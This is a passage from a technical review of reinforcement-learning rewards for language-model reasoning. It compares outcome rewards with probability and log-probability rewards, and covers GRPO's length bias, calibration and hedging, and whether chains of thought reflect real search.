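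*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) uses the value of computation directly as a training reward. The reward is the amount by which a chain of thought raises the log-probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token. The model writes four chains for each question, and training keeps those that score above the average of the four. An open model with 8 billion weights trained this way reached an average accuracy of 63.5% with 146 tokens per response. A comparison method that keeps any chain with a correct answer, whatever its length, reached 61.9% with 215 tokens. The two methods differ in how they score chains as well as in the token penalty, so the result doesn't show how much of the reduction in tokens comes from the penalty alone. Sampling only four chains also limits the method, as sampling 16 does, because training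 can't keep a good chain that the model never writes.

The assumption that beliefs follow Bayes' rule may also fail in a network. A chain of thought can raise a model's confidence without finding any evidence. Suppose a model at 60/40 reasons its way to 99% confidence in A on every such question. This leaves the average outcome reward unchanged but cuts the average Brier score by more than half. Strictly proper scores therefore discourage reasoning that only rationalises a choice, while the outcome reward does not.

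### Rewarding search without removing hedging

In theory, a reward can encourage search without encouraging commitment. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a tiny amount of a strictly proper score makes their best rule strictly proper too, with almost no loss of the incentive to search. Suppose a model reports a probability for A. It receives 0.99 if the answer it considers more likely is correct, plus one hundredth of a Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale. At even odds, the weak check then raises the expected reward by 0.0991, compared with 0.10 under the pure outcome reward, yet the model maximises its expected reward by reporting exactly what it believes. In a real training run, noise might swamp such a small incentive for honesty, and a developer would probably need a larger share of the proper score.

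A reward can also favour commitment without further computation. Suppose a 0/1 reward is combined with a penalty per token that exceeds anything the model could gain by reasoning. The model then does best by giving its most probable answer immediately, without hedging. Outcome training that makes a model commit to its answers therefore need not make it search for longer. Whether it does depends on how close the leading answers are in probability, what further reasoning could reveal, the size of the token penalty and whether the model ever happens to find a search that succeeds.

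## Whether outcome-trained models search for longer

An outcome reward with no length penalty favours any reasoning that makes a correct answer more likely. How much reasoning a model learns to write also depends on the task, the starting model and the training algorithm. In the best-known case of growth, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily over 10,400 updates, although it was not rewarded for length or for checking its work. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, length and accuracy both jumped at update 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the limit on response length. Part of that jump may come from responses that the old limit had cut off before they reached an answer.

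The gains were largest on hard problems. MATH is a set of competition problems rated from 1 to 5 in difficulty. R1-Zero's accuracy on levels 1 to 3 soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there, while its accuracy on level 5 climbed from about 55% to 90%. During the same training run, the number of words such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check" in its responses rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after 8,000.

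These word counts are weaker evidence of checking than they look, because longer text contains more of most words. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared R1-Zero with its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 MATH questions. Correct responses averaged 621 characters for the base model and 4,965 for R1-Zero, about eight times as many. If length grew by a similar factor in the responses DeepSeek searched for reflective words, those words did not become a larger share of the text. Liu and colleagues also found "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" in the base model's responses, so reinforcement learning made self-reflection more frequent but did not create it.

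### A length bias in the training algorithm

Liu and colleagues trace part of the growth to the GRPO algorithm and not to the reward. In the common form of GRPO, the program averages the update over the tokens of each response before it averages over the group. Each token therefore gets a push of

advantage / length of its response

Suppose two wrong responses both have an advantage of −1, but one has 500 tokens and the other has 5,000. Each token of the short response gets a push of −0.002 and each token of the long one gets −0.0002, so training pushes down the short response's tokens ten times as hard. This favours long responses when the answer is wrong and short ones when it is correct, because the tokens of a short correct response get a larger boost.

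The two effects oppose each other, so the formula alone doesn't establish that responses will get longer on average. An early GRPO run in *R²PO* (2026) fits the predicted pattern for wrong answers. After 100 updates, their average length on primary-school word problems had risen from 281 to 295 tokens, while the average for correct answers stayed at 212.

Liu and colleagues then tested a corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of the response's length. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with a 0/1 reward. Under both algorithms, responses grew longer while the reward was rising. Under ordinary GRPO, they kept growing after the reward's improvement slowed, and Dr. GRPO prevented most of this later growth. The two algorithms reached similar accuracy, but wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter under Dr. GRPO.

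Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always solves or almost always fails. Dr. GRPO drops this division too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. But the early growth happened with and without both divisions, so it is more likely than the later growth to be an effect of the reward.

It is uncertain how much this bias lengthened R1-Zero's responses. The training objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length. The bias should favour shorter responses when the answer is correct, but R1-Zero's correct responses grew by about the same factor as its wrong ones, which went from 1,039 to 8,206 characters. Habits learned from wrong responses may have carried over to correct ones, since a model can't predict at the start of a response whether it will succeed. R1-Zero also solved harder problems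 than its base model did, and those need longer solutions.

Several groups saw similar growth with PPO, an older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, but that doesn't settle the matter. Although the PPO formula doesn't divide by response length, all five open-source implementations that Liu and colleagues checked do.

A bias can also make responses shorter. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) compares GRPO with GSPO, a variant that treats the whole response as the unit of the update. In training runs with identical settings on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model for images and text, responses grew longer under GRPO and became much shorter under GSPO. Removing GSPO's bias toward short responses made them grow faster and improved performance on reasoning tasks. Liu and colleagues had removed a bias toward long responses without reducing accuracy. We should expect both results if the reward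 itself favours some extra length, but less than ordinary GRPO produces. But the two experiments used different models and problems, so this is only suggestive.

### Shorter reasoning without a loss of accuracy

If all the added length were useful, cutting it should lower accuracy. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models without a length penalty and with penalties of different kinds and strengths. One penalty is proportional to the response's length times the model's current accuracy on the problem, so it is strongest on easy problems.

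In many of these comparisons, accuracy rose with average length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base trained with this penalty scored 24.7% using about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version trained without a penalty scored 19.5% using more than 12,000. An outcome reward measures the accuracy of single answers, and the shorter policy was more accurate. So the reward doesn't explain why the other model wrote almost twice as much, at least if the training problems resembled the test problems. The result depends on the model, since for Qwen3-1.7B, training without a penalty did as well as the best penalised version or slightly better.

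Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and found that the most common answer kept becoming more accurate as reasoning grew longer, even where individual answers stopped improving or got worse. The samples also varied more at the longest lengths, so in these models longer reasoning went together with less commitment to a single answer.

Other methods also shorten reasoning with little loss of accuracy. *ExpThink* (2026) describes an earlier method, DLER, that cut response length by more than 70% while recovering the original accuracy. The method in *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) encourages shorter responses only on problems where every sampled response is already correct, so it doesn't discourage long reasoning on problems the model still fails.

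*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) gives an example of text that can be cut. The problem is to find which way someone faces after turning through a large angle. A model trained to be concise subtracts the full turns and converts the remainder into a compass direction, while the model trained with ordinary GRPO repeats itself at length.

Outcome rewards also do not always produce long responses. In *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GRPO runs that differed only in their random data seed ended with average lengths between 652 and 2,264 tokens, far below the limit of 10,240. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), median responses became shorter for both Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B during training on programming problems.

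### Telling search apart from longer text

Search here means generating alternatives and testing them. Long multiplication takes many tokens but involves no search, because each step follows from the last. Restating the question or repeating a finished calculation adds tokens but no new alternatives.

The simplest measure, counting words that suggest reflection, is unreliable. Liu and colleagues left "wait" and "try again" off their list because these produced too many false alarms, and they also required a second language model to confirm that a response reflected on its own work. One response they give as a false alarm tries values of k in turn, with the instruction to "increase k and check again", which is search even though it isn't self-reflection. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) uses a finer measure, in which a judge model counts the times a chain of thought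 checks its result and the times it abandons one approach for another.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined what happens after a model first reaches an answer. They collected 3,427 responses to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and used another model to mark each candidate answer. More than 90% of the passages between one candidate and the next left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

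When extra tokens carry no penalty, this rechecking is worthwhile even if it only occasionally corrects the answer. But the models rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is harder to explain as useful search. Half of the eight models had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, so they may have copied the habit from it.

The opening word of a response can trigger long reasoning with backtracking. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), responses that open with "Okay" or "Alright" consistently backtrack, run much longer and do better on mathematics tests. In another setting, the model does better with short, direct reasoning, which follows openings such as "To", but it still mostly produces the longer kind.

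In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) measured search by having a language model draw each chain of thought as a graph and mark the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. Across ten reasoning models, when they compared responses to the same question, chains with a smaller share of abandoned steps were more often correct. For most of the models, shorter chains were also more often correct. This alone doesn't show that search harms accuracy, since a model that is about to fail may try more approaches first.

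To test for a causal effect, Feng and colleagues edited 240 chains that had led to wrong answers. They cut each chain off after an abandoned attempt and had the model continue from there eight times. They compared three versions, with the abandoned attempt left in, replaced by a short summary, or deleted. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the correct answer.

| Model and abandoned attempt | Left in | Summarised | Deleted |
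| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7 | 22.6 | 23.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, first | 28.1 | 29.5 | 36.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B, last | 16.5 | 25.2 | 27.3 |

When a model searches in text, each abandoned attempt uses tokens and still lowers the chance of success afterwards. An outcome reward reflects this loss of accuracy, so it should favour searches that find the answer with few failed branches rather than simply more search.

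All these measures miss search that isn't written out. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a network that runs the same layers repeatedly before it answers, and records its answer probabilities at each of 30 steps. In 32% of cases, the network moved toward one answer and then backtracked, usually from the wrong option closest in meaning to the question.

### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

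Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether models use the reasoning they write. They cut off a chain of thought after each token and forced the model to answer at once. Let p_k be the probability of the model's final answer after the first k tokens, and p_T the probability after the whole chain of T tokens. Their first measure, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is

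CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a yes/no forecast of p_k and one of p_T. It is zero when the two are equal and grows as they move apart. CIR is close to zero if the model assigns 95% probability to its final answer before writing anything and the probability stays there, and high if the probability stays low until the last few steps.

Their second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether someone else could follow the chain. They remove the answer from the text and ask another language model to work it out, once with the original question and once without. SR is the share of chains for which the two answers agree. The test is lenient, since a chain can pass with steps missing.

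Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on each of 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and small algorithmic exercises, allowing up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. Accuracy improved, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. At the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model's answer was mostly fixed before it began to reason. In the most extreme case, a number puzzle called futoshiki, a model's entire chain of thought was "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt.

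They also trained models to answer the same tasks without reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, these models were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than the models that reasoned. On tasks where either measure ended high, the models that reasoned were 18 points more accurate. Outcome training had kept the reasoning on tasks where it improved the answers and weakened it on many where it did not.

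Reasoning could still help on the tasks where it declined. For eight of these tasks, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on worked examples from a stronger model before outcome training. After outcome training, CIR reached about 0.4 with 64 examples, compared with about 0.05 with none. Final accuracy was roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples, compared with about 30% with none. The original model rarely or never wrote useful reasoning, so outcome training had little or nothing to reinforce.

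On the hardest MATH problems, outcome training alone raised CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%, and the chains became longer and more detailed. On the puzzle tasks too, chain length was a fair guide to how much the model used its chain. The correlation between length and CIR was 0.7 for a 1.5-billion-weight model.

A high CIR doesn't prove that a model searched, because an answer depends just as much on a straightforward calculation as on a search. A model with a low CIR can have an answer ready and still follow text that contradicts it. When Yaldiz and colleagues substituted a chain that argued for a different option, their models almost always switched to that option.

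### Tasks where checking is easier than solving

In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence that an outcome reward can lengthen search itself. They argue that this happens when a model is better at checking answers than at producing them. Suppose each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, and the model can always recognise a correct answer. The chance that all k attempts fail is then p^k. If p is 0.8, the model succeeds 20% of the time with one attempt, 67% with five and 89% with ten. If it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, it still succeeds only 20% of the time when it makes ten attempts and picks one.

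The researchers tested this by training Llama 3.2 3B on two tasks, with a reward of 1 or 0 in both. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. The equation is hard to find, but checking it takes one line of arithmetic. The other task was multiplying multi-digit numbers, where the model seldom checked its work. On Countdown, responses became clearly longer during training, and accuracy rose as the researchers raised the token limit from 512 to 2,048. On multiplication, response length fluctuated well below the limit, and accuracy stopped improving once the limit passed 2,048.

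Setlur and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on multiplication examples that included checks of the intermediate products, and repeated the outcome training. Responses now grew much as they had on Countdown. The task and the reward were the same, so the difference came from what the model could already do before outcome training. The model without checks also benefited less from extra tokens at test time. Its accuracy rose by no more than 2% when the researchers allowed 16 times as many tokens.

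The bias in GRPO doesn't easily explain this kind of growth. Setlur and colleagues also trained a model on Countdown and mathematics problems with a version of GRPO that gives every token in the group equal weight, regardless of response length. When they also discarded the updates from wrong responses, the model wrote shorter responses with fewer checks, and its entropy collapsed. With those updates included, training had made short failed attempts less likely and longer responses with more attempts or checks more likely.

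Training on incorrect responses can lengthen a model's reasoning through the bias from dividing by length, through real search, or through both. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that training on both correct and incorrect responses produces longer outputs than training on correct ones alone, and attributes this to the division by length. Others have used this finding as evidence that the extra length is an artefact, but it doesn't separate the two causes. To do that, an experiment has to remove the bias and then count the alternatives and checks in the reasoning, as Setlur and colleagues did.

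Setlur and colleagues found that training on hard problems with a low token limit discouraged exploration, because the model had to commit to an answer early. So they raised the limit and the difficulty in stages. A model trained this way with a limit of 16,000 tokens kept improving when they allowed it 32,000, whereas the other open models they tested gained almost nothing from the same increase.

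No experiment has measured how much of R1-Zero's eightfold growth in response length is search and how much is artefact, and the balance probably differs by task. The evidence that responses grew because search was rewarded is good on Countdown, where extra attempts help because the model can recognise a correct answer. It is fairly good on hard competition mathematics, where accuracy, length and the answer's dependence on the reasoning rose together. It is poor where length keeps growing after the reward has levelled off, or where the model repeatedly confirms easy answers. On puzzles that a small model can learn to answer directly, the same reward can make reasoning almost disappear.

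These experiments also don't show whether an outcome reward lengthens search more than a proper score would, since none of them trained the same model under both. Changing the reward can change the length of the search. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that chains of thought at first became shorter under log-probability rewards.

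## Reasoning trained on the probability of the right answer

Comparing an outcome reward with a proper score requires training the same model under both. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* comes closest to this experiment. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues at Meta trained models to write a chain of thought before answering, and varied the scoring.

### Three rewards for a chain of thought

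Each training question x comes with a reference answer a*. The model writes a chain of thought z, after which it has some probability π(a* | x, z) of giving the reference answer. The main comparison is between three rewards:

- The outcome reward samples an answer and gives 1 if it matches a* and 0 otherwise.
- The probability reward is π(a* | x, z).
- The log-probability reward is log π(a* | x, z).

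To calculate the probability, the training program keeps the model's reasoning chain but replaces its answer with the reference answer. If the model would give the reference answer 70% of the time after a certain chain, the outcome reward is 1 for 70% of samples, while the probability reward is always 0.7 and the log-probability reward is always −0.36.

The probability reward comes from *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2026), which calls its method VeriFree because it needs no program to check answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues prove that when only one string counts as correct, this reward has the same expected value as the outcome reward, and that its training updates are never noisier. Comparing these two rewards therefore tests the effect of noise, and comparing the probability with its log tests the effect of the score's shape.

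In the VeriFree paper's own tests, the method did about as well as training in which another language model judged the answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Qwen3 models with 8 billion weights scored 67.2% with VeriFree and 65.9% with the judge. Models with 1.7 billion weights scored 46.9% with VeriFree and 47.0% with the judge.

*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) instead gives an answer partial credit according to how likely the model is to produce the reference answer after seeing the answer it gave. This helps with answers that differ from the reference only in wording. But the model still receives a grade for each answer it samples, so if we treat those grades as fixed, it does best by always giving the answer with the highest average grade.

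### Training the chain and the answer

The probability and log-probability rewards depend on the model's own weights, so training can raise them in two ways. For the log-probability reward, the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises the average reward fastest, is

E[log π(a* | x, z) ∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(a* | x, z)]

The left-hand term is reinforcement learning on the chain. It raises the probability of a chain if the reference answer is more likely after that chain than after the others sampled for the same question. The right-hand term is ordinary supervised training, which raises the probability of the reference answer after whatever chain the model wrote.

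The probability reward has the same two terms, but it multiplies the supervised term by π(a* | x, z). If the model gives the reference answer only a 1% chance, the supervised term has a hundredth of the weight it has under the log-probability reward.

Zhou and colleagues think that the constant weight may encourage poor reasoning. In their example, the model reasons that 7 apples are left when the correct answer is 6. The log-probability reward still trains the model to answer 6 after that reasoning, so the answer no longer follows from it.

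But the constant weight also produces a calibrated forecast. On questions where A is right 60% of the time, it moves the model's probability for A toward 60%, as the log score does, whereas the probability reward pushes that probability toward 100%. If chains that end in "7 apples" are wrong 40% of the time, a forecaster should keep 40% of its probability for other answers.

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for any single question, the same policy maximises both the outcome reward and the log of the model's overall probability of success, since the log rises whenever the probability does. This fits the 60/40 case, because the two objectives differ only when the model must give the same forecast for questions with different answers.

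### Accuracy and perplexity

Kwiatkowski and colleagues used two small instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. Two of their datasets, MATH and DeepScaleR, contain mathematics problems with short answers. MATH has about 7,000 training problems and DeepScaleR has about 39,000. The model wrote 32 reasoning chains of up to 1,024 tokens for each question. The reward described as "0/1" was actually 100 for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 for anything else.

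The table gives averages over two training runs. Greedy accuracy is the percentage of correct answers when the model picks the most likely token at each step, and sampled accuracy is the percentage when it draws tokens from its probabilities. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the reference answer, and equals e raised to minus the average log-probability per token. A perplexity of 1 means the model is certain of the right tokens, and 2 is as bad as guessing evenly between two tokens at every step. The last column shows supervised training without a chain of thought.

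| Model, dataset and measure | Outcome reward | Probability | Log-probability | No chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, MATH, greedy | 42.7 | 44.2 | 43.3 | 14.4 |
| Llama, MATH, sampled | 41.4 | 41.4 | 34.7 | 10.0 |
| Llama, MATH, perplexity | 13.87 | 7.14 | 2.21 | 2.63 |
| Qwen, MATH, greedy | 55.9 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 18.3 |
| Qwen, MATH, sampled | 55.4 | 53.3 | 44.2 | 12.0 |
| Qwen, MATH, perplexity | 8.25 | 5.85 | 1.55 | 1.99 |
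| Llama, DeepScaleR, greedy | 28.6 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 9.9 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR, sampled | 28.5 | 28.5 | 18.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR, perplexity | 16.89 | 10.28 | 2.30 | 2.74 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR, greedy | 38.3 | 38.7 | 37.9 | 11.5 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR, sampled | 38.6 | 36.8 | 25.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR, perplexity | 34.85 | 15.28 | 1.80 | 2.14 |

The log-probability reward matched or beat the outcome reward on greedy accuracy in three of the four settings and was 0.4 points behind in the other. Models trained with it had far lower perplexity in all four. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) also found little difference in accuracy between Qwen2.5 models trained with a binary reward and those trained with a log-probability reward. On mathematics and science tests, greedy accuracy averaged 31.48% with the binary reward and 31.49% with the log-probability reward. On general tests,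 the averages were 34.56% and 36.37%, respectively.

The gap between greedy and sampled accuracy is the clearest sign of hedging. If a calibrated model gives one answer 60% and the other 40%, it is right 60% of the time when it picks the likelier answer, but only 52% of the time when it samples. After outcome training there was almost no gap, so the model had nearly always settled on one answer by the end of its reasoning. After log-probability training the gap was between 9 and 14 points, so the models still gave some probability to other answers.

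This pattern also helps settle a disagreement. Tang and colleagues found that a simple log-probability reward did worse than outcome training on MATH, and Zhou and colleagues cited this to support their own method. Kwiatkowski and colleagues think the earlier result came from sampling the answers. Sampling puts a hedging model at a disadvantage even if its most likely answers are just as good.

The perplexity figures also fit the theory. If the probability a model gives the correct answer falls from 1% to 0.01%, the probability reward drops by only 0.0099, while its log drops by 4.6. Training on the probability reward therefore does little to discourage confident wrong answers. The two rewards that share an expected value also gave similar results, with high perplexity and high sampled accuracy, so noise in the outcome reward isn't the main cause of the difference.

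Outcome training produced worse forecasts than a log-probability reward did, but it made them clearly worse than before training in only one of the four settings. In that setting, Qwen's perplexity on DeepScaleR rose from 13 to 35. Qwen's perplexity on MATH barely changed, and Llama's fell from 67 to 14, probably in part because the model learned the answer format.

Perplexity also improves when a model becomes more accurate, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. Greedy accuracy was about the same here, so most of the difference probably comes from confidence. But some of the hedging may be about notation. The graders required an exact match with the reference answer, so a model could put nearly all its probability on one value and still split it between "8/5" and "1.6".

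Notation matters more in a similar test by Tang and colleagues. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 22,000 mathematics problems. Their own method improved the log score on test questions, but outcome training did not. However, their grader accepted any expression equivalent to the right answer. Outcome training can therefore raise the total probability of all the correct forms without raising the probability of the form in the dataset, so a poor log score in this test is weak evidence of overconfidence.

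One result fits the theory less well. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tried a reward equal to the average probability of the tokens in the reference answer, without a log. This is not a proper score, yet Llama's perplexity on MATH was 2.95, much closer to the log-probability reward's 2.21 than to the probability reward's 7.14. This may be because the program supplies the earlier reference tokens when it scores each later one, so a model that gets the first token wrong can still earn reward for the rest. Under the probability reward, a single unlikely token makes the probability of the whole answer tiny.

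### Averaging over chains of thought

The log-probability reward scores the forecast at the end of one chain, but the model's full forecast is an average over all the chains it might write. Suppose 60% of chains give A a probability of 98% and the rest give it 2%. The average forecast is

0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 59.6%

which is almost exactly right for a 60/40 question. When A is true, the average forecast has a log score of −0.52, while single chains average −1.58, because four in ten of them are confidently wrong.

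The single-chain reward therefore penalises a model that hedges by reaching different conclusions in different chains, even if the proportions are right. If the chains' conclusions reveal nothing about which answer is correct, the model does better by ending every chain with a probability of 60%. The log of an average is never lower than the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality), so the single-chain reward is a lower bound on the score of the full forecast.

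Tang and colleagues' method, JEPO, narrows the gap by scoring a group of n chains together:

reward = log[(1/n) Σ π(a* | x, z_i)]

In the example, with A true, the expected reward is −1.58 for one chain, −0.97 for two and −0.65 for four, and it approaches −0.52 as the group grows. JEPO credits each chain with the difference between the group's score with and without it. If three of four chains give the true answer 2% and the other gives it 98%, the average is 26% with the good chain and 2% without it. That chain's credit is log(0.26/0.02), or about 2.6. If the other three chains had also given the answer 98%, its credit would have been zero. JEPO can therefore preserve a correct line of reasoning that only a minority of chains follow.

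On MATH, Tang and colleagues found that larger groups reached higher accuracy for the same amount of drift from the starting model. With the 70-billion-parameter model, JEPO reached about 70% accuracy on the test problems, modestly better than outcome training.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared JEPO with the single-chain reward, using groups of four chains. JEPO's sampled answers were 3.5 to 6.2 points more accurate in all four settings, but its single-chain log scores were worse. We should expect this if JEPO lets individual chains commit more firmly while the group hedges. But when they averaged the forecasts of 32 chains, JEPO's log scores were no better than the single-chain reward's. They concluded that the extra complexity wasn't worthwhile in their setting.

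On DeepScaleR, averaging over 32 chains instead of using one improved the log score per token of the outcome-trained Llama model from −2.77 to −2.01, and that of the Qwen model from −3.55 to −2.38. The models trained on log-probability gained 0.04 or less. So some of the outcome-trained models' uncertainty showed up as different answers in different chains. But their averaged forecasts were still much worse than those of the models trained without any chain of thought, which scored −1.01 and −0.76.

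*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also approximates the score of the full forecast, using only 0/1 grades, by summing pass@k terms. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that taking the log divides each question's update by the model's chance of success. Compared with ordinary outcome training, this multiplies the update by 100 for a question the model solves 1% of the time, but only by 2 for one it solves half the time.

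### How long the models reasoned

On the problems with short answers, models trained on the log-probability reward first wrote shorter reasoning chains and then returned to longer ones, while models trained on the outcome or probability reward showed no such dip. At the end of training, neither kind of reward consistently gave longer chains, measured by average number of tokens.

| Model and dataset | Before training | Outcome reward | Probability | Log-probability |
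| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, MATH | 327 | 321 | 314 | 299 |
| Qwen, MATH | 222 | 452 | 429 | 381 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 355 | 295 | 340 | 437 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 218 | 454 | 481 | 533 |

The log-probability reward produced the shortest chains on MATH and the longest on DeepScaleR, where the models solved fewer problems. With groups of four chains, its chains were again shorter than the outcome reward's on MATH and longer on DeepScaleR, though for Qwen on DeepScaleR the difference was only 7 tokens. The DeepScaleR results contradict the idea that long reasoning requires outcome rewards. But longer chains don't necessarily involve more search, and the smaller differences could be due to chance, since each setting had only two runs.

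The results were very different on the two long-form datasets, one with about 50,000 theorem proofs from NuminaMath and the other, Alpaca, with about 50,000 general instructions and mostly long answers. With the log-probability reward, Llama's chains on the proofs fell from 474 tokens to 9 and Qwen's from 226 to 5. The format alone takes up 5 tokens, so the reasoning had practically disappeared. On Alpaca, the chains fell to 14 and 17 tokens, and neither model's chains recovered on either dataset.

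The models' forecasts still improved. On the proofs, Llama's perplexity fell from 3.62 to 3.04 and Qwen's from 3.27 to 2.77. Supervised training without a chain of thought gave the same results, so the models had in effect become supervised ones.

The probability reward left the chains on the proofs at their original length, but the models learned nothing from it. A 300-token proof with a perplexity of 3 has a probability of about 10^−143. Lowering the perplexity to 2.9 raises the log-probability by about 10, but changes the probability by far too little to train on. On Alpaca, the probability reward shortened the chains to 59 tokens for Llama and 17 for Qwen, so shortening on long-form answers isn't unique to the log-probability reward. The results for these two datasets do not include the outcome reward. A model would almost never get that reward on the proofs, because it would have to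 match a whole proof word for word.

### Why the chains became shorter

Kwiatkowski and colleagues say they have no complete explanation, but they offer evidence for a partial one. They had the untrained Llama model write 1,000 chains for each of 100 questions from each dataset, then compared the chains' lengths with their rewards. Within a typical question, longer chains went with a lower log-probability for the correct answer, on both MATH and the proofs. Training compares chains for the same question, so it should shorten them at first. On MATH, length had a slightly positive correlation with the plain probability, which fits the absence of a dip in length under that reward.

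The starting models also predicted the reference answer better directly after the question than after writing their own chain of thought. A forecaster who followed Bayes' rule could never expect thinking to make its predictions worse. These models can therefore improve their log score by dropping the chain.

The researchers tried three remedies on the long-form answers:

- A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the chains longer but made the forecasts worse.
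- A penalty for every token by which a chain fell short of a threshold, from 100 to 500 tokens, had the same drawback.
- A "warm start" first trained the model to predict answers that came after its own chains. The chains then settled at roughly 100 to 200 tokens, but the forecasts only matched those of supervised training.

They suggest two further explanations. First, long chains may take longer to train because it is harder to tell which of their many tokens helped. This could explain a dip and recovery, but not why only the log-probability reward produced this pattern on the mathematics problems. Second, a model may be able to reason inside its layers while it writes a long answer, but not a short one, which would make a separate chain less useful when the answer is long.

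Variation between chains could also contribute. The single-chain reward penalises this variation, so a model can raise its score by writing almost nothing. But JEPO reduces this penalty, and its chains on the long-form answers also collapsed, to between 14 and 34 tokens.

### Whether hedging replaced search

On the mathematics problems, the models trained on log-probability hedged more but still reasoned at length, ending training with chains of thought several hundred tokens long. With greedy decoding, they were about as accurate as the outcome-trained models, and they forecast better than models without a chain of thought.

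On the long-form answers, the models stopped producing chains of thought, but they probably did not lose useful search as a result. The original chains made the forecasts worse, and without them the models did no worse than under supervised training. Training on these datasets also rewards matching the exact wording of one proof or reply when many others would be acceptable, and thinking harder about a theorem may do little to predict which words the proof's author chose.

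A more serious possibility is that the log-probability reward makes a model stop writing reasoning chains before it learns to write helpful ones. Results from Tang and colleagues give this some support. They trained on proofs with JEPO for about ten times as long as Kwiatkowski and colleagues did, with larger batches and a lower learning rate, and their models eventually predicted the reference proofs better than supervised models did. A proper score may therefore reward useful reasoning in the end, but still discourage a model that reasons badly from writing the chains it needs to improve.

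### Guessing the next token after reasoning

Ordinary text is far more plentiful than questions with reference answers, and two groups have added reasoning to pretraining on it, using opposite kinds of reward. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) treats each next token as a question. The model reads a passage, writes a chain of thought and makes one guess. The reward is 1 if the guess matches the start of the true continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise.

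The training started from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and used the text of 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions. A smaller model first filtered out the tokens that were easy to predict. After training, the model correctly predicted 45.1% of tokens on the easiest of three test sets and 23.8% on the hardest, compared with 41.6% and 20.4% for the original model when it chose its most likely token without reasoning. Some of the gain may come from the extra training on this kind of text.

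The training also helped with other tasks. Before any further reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro and from 51.2% to 56.3% on a set of problems with checkable answers. Continued ordinary pretraining on the same text cut the latter score to 10.7%, probably because it disrupted the distilled model's tendency to reason.

But these figures all measure accuracy, so they are of little use for judging the quality of the forecasts. As with any outcome reward, the model scores highest by always guessing the most likely token, whereas ordinary pretraining rewards it for reporting the probabilities it actually assigns. The researchers also removed the easy tokens, which concentrated training on the places where those probabilities are most spread out. In one example, the model's chain of thought includes "examples", "steps" and "methods" as possible continuations of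 "we can go over some", but the model must still end with a single guess.

Dong and colleagues tested another reward, in which a correct token earns 1 and a wrong token earns the probability the model assigned to it. A wrong token assigned 90% would earn 0.9, so the reward favours confident mistakes over hesitant ones. They report generally comparable performance. Testing accuracy alone would miss much of the harm such a reward could do to a forecast.

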